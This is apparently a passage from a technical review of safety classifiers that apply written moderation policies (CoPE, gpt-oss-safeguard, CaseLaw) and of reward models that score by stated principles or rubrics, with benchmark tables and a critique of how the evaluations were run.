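In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) deliberately built training data that pairs identical posts with policies that give them opposite labels. A broad policy on hate speech might ban subtle slights against many groups, while a narrow one bans only violent threats against a few. A slight is then a violation in one training example and acceptable in another, so no rule based on the post alone can fit both labels.

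The method needs policies clear enough to determine a label for every post. With a vague policy, such as a ban on offensive content about protected groups, a model can do well by following a general sense of what is offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore refined each policy.

1. A person writes the policy.
2. Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and a person tidies the result.
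3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both wordings.
4. People review only the posts that received different labels, decide which label is right, and revise the policy to remove the ambiguity.
5. The team repeats the process until the labels under the two wordings agree with an F1 above 0.9.

Agreement between the wordings is weaker evidence of clarity than it seems. If SafetyKit had used its own concept of hate speech regardless of either text, its labels would have agreed perfectly, and nobody would have reviewed them. It must have used the text to some extent, because stricter and more lenient policies produced different labels. But if it missed the same hate speech under both wordings, the error could enter the training data unnoticed.

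The team started with a moderate policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and wrote four versions of each that differed in strictness. In some areas they also deleted individual parts of the definition, such as one of the protected groups, which gave about 15 to 25 policies per area. The finished model, CoPE, is a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that outputs 1 or 0.

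The team tested CoPE on posts and policies it hadn't seen. The new policies were still variations within the same seven areas, so the tests don't show how well CoPE would apply a definition of an entirely new category. The policies also avoid criteria that require judging the writer's intentions. A veiled threat is a threat because of what its writer intends, so this restriction may exclude some of the hardest-to-find examples that lack the obvious cue.

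### One policy, three levels of recall

The table compares CoPE with GPT-4o, which received the same policies. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | CoPE: precision | CoPE: recall | CoPE: F1 | GPT-4o: precision | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89 | 93 | 91 | 97 | 78 | 87 |
| Hate speech, outside data (Ethos) | 80 | 88 | 84 | 91 | 78 | 84 |
| Toxic speech | 93 | 87 | 90 | 64 | 89 | 75 |
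| Sexual content | 96 | 83 | 89 | 95 | 72 | 82 |
| Self-harm | 83 | 93 | 88 | 84 | 93 | 88 |
| Harassment | 69 | 78 | 73 | 100 | 17 | 30 |

These results call for some caution because the two lead authors work at Zentropi, which sells a content-labelling system of this kind, and most of the test sets are internal. The internal labels appear to come from the same procedure as the training labels, which gives CoPE an advantage if that procedure has consistent biases. On Ethos, the external test set, CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84%. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two classifiers with fixed categories, scored 83% and 82%, so a model evidently doesn't need to follow the details of a policy to do well on Ethos.

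The harassment results show most clearly that giving a model a written policy doesn't guarantee it will find most violations. Of three models that received the same policies, GPT-4o had no false positives but found only 17% of the violations, while CoPE found 78%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, found 87%, but only 35% of the posts it flagged were violations.

GPT-4o's recall may have been only 17% because it interpreted harassment more narrowly than the policies define it. Inconsistent labels could also have contributed, since Chakrabarti and colleagues can't tell whether CoPE's own weak result comes from inconsistent data or from the difficulty of the category. GPT-4o is an old model, so its result is weak evidence about how current models perform.

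A high F1 also doesn't prove that a model follows the policy. Suppose a strict policy forbids 500 of 1,000 posts and a lenient one forbids 400 of those 500. A model that flags the same 500 posts under both policies has an F1 of 100% under the strict one and 89% under the lenient one, where its precision is 80% and its recall is 100%. Its average F1 is about 94%, although its verdicts never change. The share of verdicts that change when the correct label changes would directly measure whether the model follows the policy, but CoPE's results don't include it.

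### OpenAI's policy-reading classifier

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for the same purpose, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the models receive the policy together with the content and reason step by step before giving a verdict. OpenAI first developed this approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

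OpenAI published its test results separately, in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In one test, the models apply several policies to each text at once. A model counts as right on a text only if all its verdicts are right.

| Model | All verdicts right (%) |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 |
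| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1 |

Training on policies raised the larger model's score by 14 points and the smaller one's by 11.5. The scores look low partly because a model must be right on every policy at once to get credit. OpenAI doesn't state the number of policies, but if errors are independent, 46.3% would mean that the larger model was right about 86% of the time on each of five policies, or 93% on each of ten.

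On two public sets, the larger model had an F1 of 82.9% and 79.3%, up from 80.4% and 76.7% before the extra training. As with CoPE, none of these figures shows whether the verdict on a given text changes with the policy. OpenAI warns that the models' written reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given, and acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform these models.

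Members without the cue can also be missed before a model applies the written policy. Reasoning about every message is slow and expensive, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner will examine. These classifiers learn from labelled examples, so they can have the shortcuts described in earlier sections. OpenAI tunes them for high recall, but Safety Reasoner never receives the content they miss. If a small classifier finds 90% of members and Safety Reasoner recognises 90% of those, the combined recall is 81%.

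### Changing the cases instead of the text

A developer can also express a new policy by relabelling stored cases. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also called RedNote. One model picks out the most suspicious passages in each new post and summarises the post's main claim, topic and manner of expression. Another model converts this summary into a list of numbers. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. If none is, the post goes to a person.

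The test used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which experts had sorted into four levels of risk. A policy revision that added exceptions changed the correct labels of 10,000 posts but not the posts themselves. This makes it a large-scale changed-definition test. The table gives the average recall over the four levels.

| Method | Recall before the change (%) | Recall after the change (%) |
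|---|---|---|
| General model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8 | 46.1 |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| CaseLaw | 83.9 | 82.8 |

The trained model declined about as much as we would expect if it had ignored the change. It would still have been right on 76.6% of the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same, or 61% of all posts. A few of its old mistakes would also have become right by luck, bringing the total to about 63%. This estimate is approximate because it treats recall as accuracy and assumes that errors are spread evenly. The model had seen policy information during training, but that evidently did little to help it adapt.

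CaseLaw's success is less impressive than it looks in the table, because experts gave the system new labels for the stored cases that the revision affected. If the changes were spread evenly, that was about 8,000 cases. The trained model apparently didn't get these labels. Retraining it on them would make the comparison fairer, and would take more computing time but no more human work.

A case library also has the same weaknesses as labelled examples. A post that resembles nothing in the library goes to a person, which helps protect against missing unusual members. But a veiled threat that looks like a friendly message may resemble many harmless cases closely enough that they would outvote any correct one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the library's accuracy, coverage and balance. They work for the platform or with its staff, and they built the main test themselves.

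### Reward models that score by a stated principle

Reward models can also be given a written principle that states what makes an answer good, instead of inferring what people like from their choices. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 such principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. One is to use clear and concise language without jargon. They used 150 of the principles to train a model based on Qwen3-8B, which reads a principle, a prompt and several answers, reasons about them, then scores and ranks the answers. They kept the other 50 for a test called RABench.

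To get the correct rankings for RABench, the RewardAnything team combined the judgements of four large language models, had two people check each result, and kept the 1,002 rankings that both accepted. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before the training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1, which may have benefited from being one of the four judges. RewardAnything's accuracy dropped to 67.4% when the team removed the principles from both training and testing, and to 73.9% when it kept the principles but turned off the reasoning. The second result fits Sadhu and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps a model combine a rule with a case.

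RABench does not strictly test whether a model follows a changed definition. FsfairX, a conventional reward model trained on general preferences, scored 71.4%, about the same as the untrained Qwen3-8B. Much of each ranking must therefore depend on the general quality of the answers, regardless of the principle. A harder test would use only pairs of answers whose order reverses when the principle changes.

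### Do length and style biases survive an explicit instruction?

RM-Bench offers some evidence on this question, because the correct answer is the more elaborate one in its Easy pairs and the less elaborate one in its Hard pairs. Yu and colleagues gave the models a principle that put factual correctness ahead of length and presentation, which should close the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs.

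| Model | Easy pairs (%) | Hard pairs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 89.3 | 52.6 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 72.1 | 50.3 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 13.1 |
| RewardAnything | 89.4 | 84.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4 | 74.4 | 2.0 |

The bias can persist despite a direct instruction. GPT-4.1 was still much more likely to choose the correct answer when that answer was also the more elaborate one. This gap was far larger for the Skywork model, which learned from comparisons. But some of the figures for conventional reward models come from earlier papers, so Skywork may not have received the principle.

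RewardAnything did best on the Hard pairs, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the explicit principle. The table only partly supports this, because Qwen3-8B, the model they started from, already had almost no gap between Easy and Hard pairs. Their training raised its accuracy by 13 points on the Easy pairs and 10 on the Hard ones, so it mainly made the model better at recognising correct answers. Measuring the principle's contribution would require testing the same model on these pairs with and without the principle.

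Yu and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities and structured rules worked better than vaguer ones. This suggests that a developer who wants to stop a judge from favouring longer responses should list the qualities that matter and say which takes precedence.

A *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging an answer, is a more detailed kind of written definition. In the Skill-RM results given earlier, rubrics and checking tools together raised the RM-Bench average by less than two points, and the tools may account for part of that gain. The underlying model already did well on RM-Bench without a rubric.

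Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared the reasons language models gave for their choices with the reasons people gave. Like Lai and colleagues, they found cases where a judge picked the right answer for a bad reason. In one example, a model correctly preferred one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but praised its structure and called both answers factually correct. The human reviewer had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors. If the better-structured answer had contained the errors, the same reasoning would have led to the wrong choice.

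Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly but gave flawed reasons in about 26% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 34%. These rates are approximate because Gemini judged whether the reasons matched the human ones, and its judgements agreed with the researchers' in about 92% of 49 cases. Training a model to match both the human choices and the human reasons made its choices more accurate on new pairs. This suggests that it helps to tell a judge which point decides a particular case, although the reviewers' comments weren't rubrics.

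### When the definition leaves something out

A definition can also be incomplete because its author forgot part of the category. Li and colleagues simulated this by taking content that violated a policy and deleting only the rule it violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B gave this verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%.

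The figure for Qwen3-4B may overstate how closely it follows the policy. The model missed many violations even with the full policy (its F1 was 26.9%), so some of its "safe" verdicts may have had nothing to do with the missing rule. For DynaGuard, some content may also have violated one of the remaining rules, but a model that follows the text closely would probably have changed far more verdicts than DynaGuard did.

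When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, all three models labeled nearly everything safe, so what DynaGuard flags does depend on its instructions. It seems that giving it some rules is enough to make it look for violations, and that it then relies partly on what it already classes as harmful.

This fault can help a developer who forgot a rule, because DynaGuard would still catch many of the members that the definition omits. But the developer might then believe that the definition is complete, and discover the gap only after switching to a model that follows the text more faithfully. For example, if a hate speech policy leaves out one protected group, as some of CoPE's training policies do on purpose, a model that applies the policy perfectly will miss all the hate aimed at that group.

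When a reward model's rubric omits a quality that users value, selecting answers by that rubric can also make the omitted quality worse. Suppose that users value completeness and brevity equally, but the rubric covers only completeness. Suppose also that both qualities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of −0.5 because complete answers tend to be longer. If the reward model follows the rubric perfectly, picking the best of 16 answers raises completeness by an average of 1.77, as in the earlier selection model, but lowers brevity by 0.88. The total gain is 0.88, half of the 1.77 that a rubric covering both qualities would achieve. If users cared twice as much about brevity as about completeness, the total gain would be zero.

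The chosen answers would be longer than average, as they are with a reward model that has a length bias. But training the reward model to follow the rubric more closely wouldn't help here, because the mistake is in the rubric.
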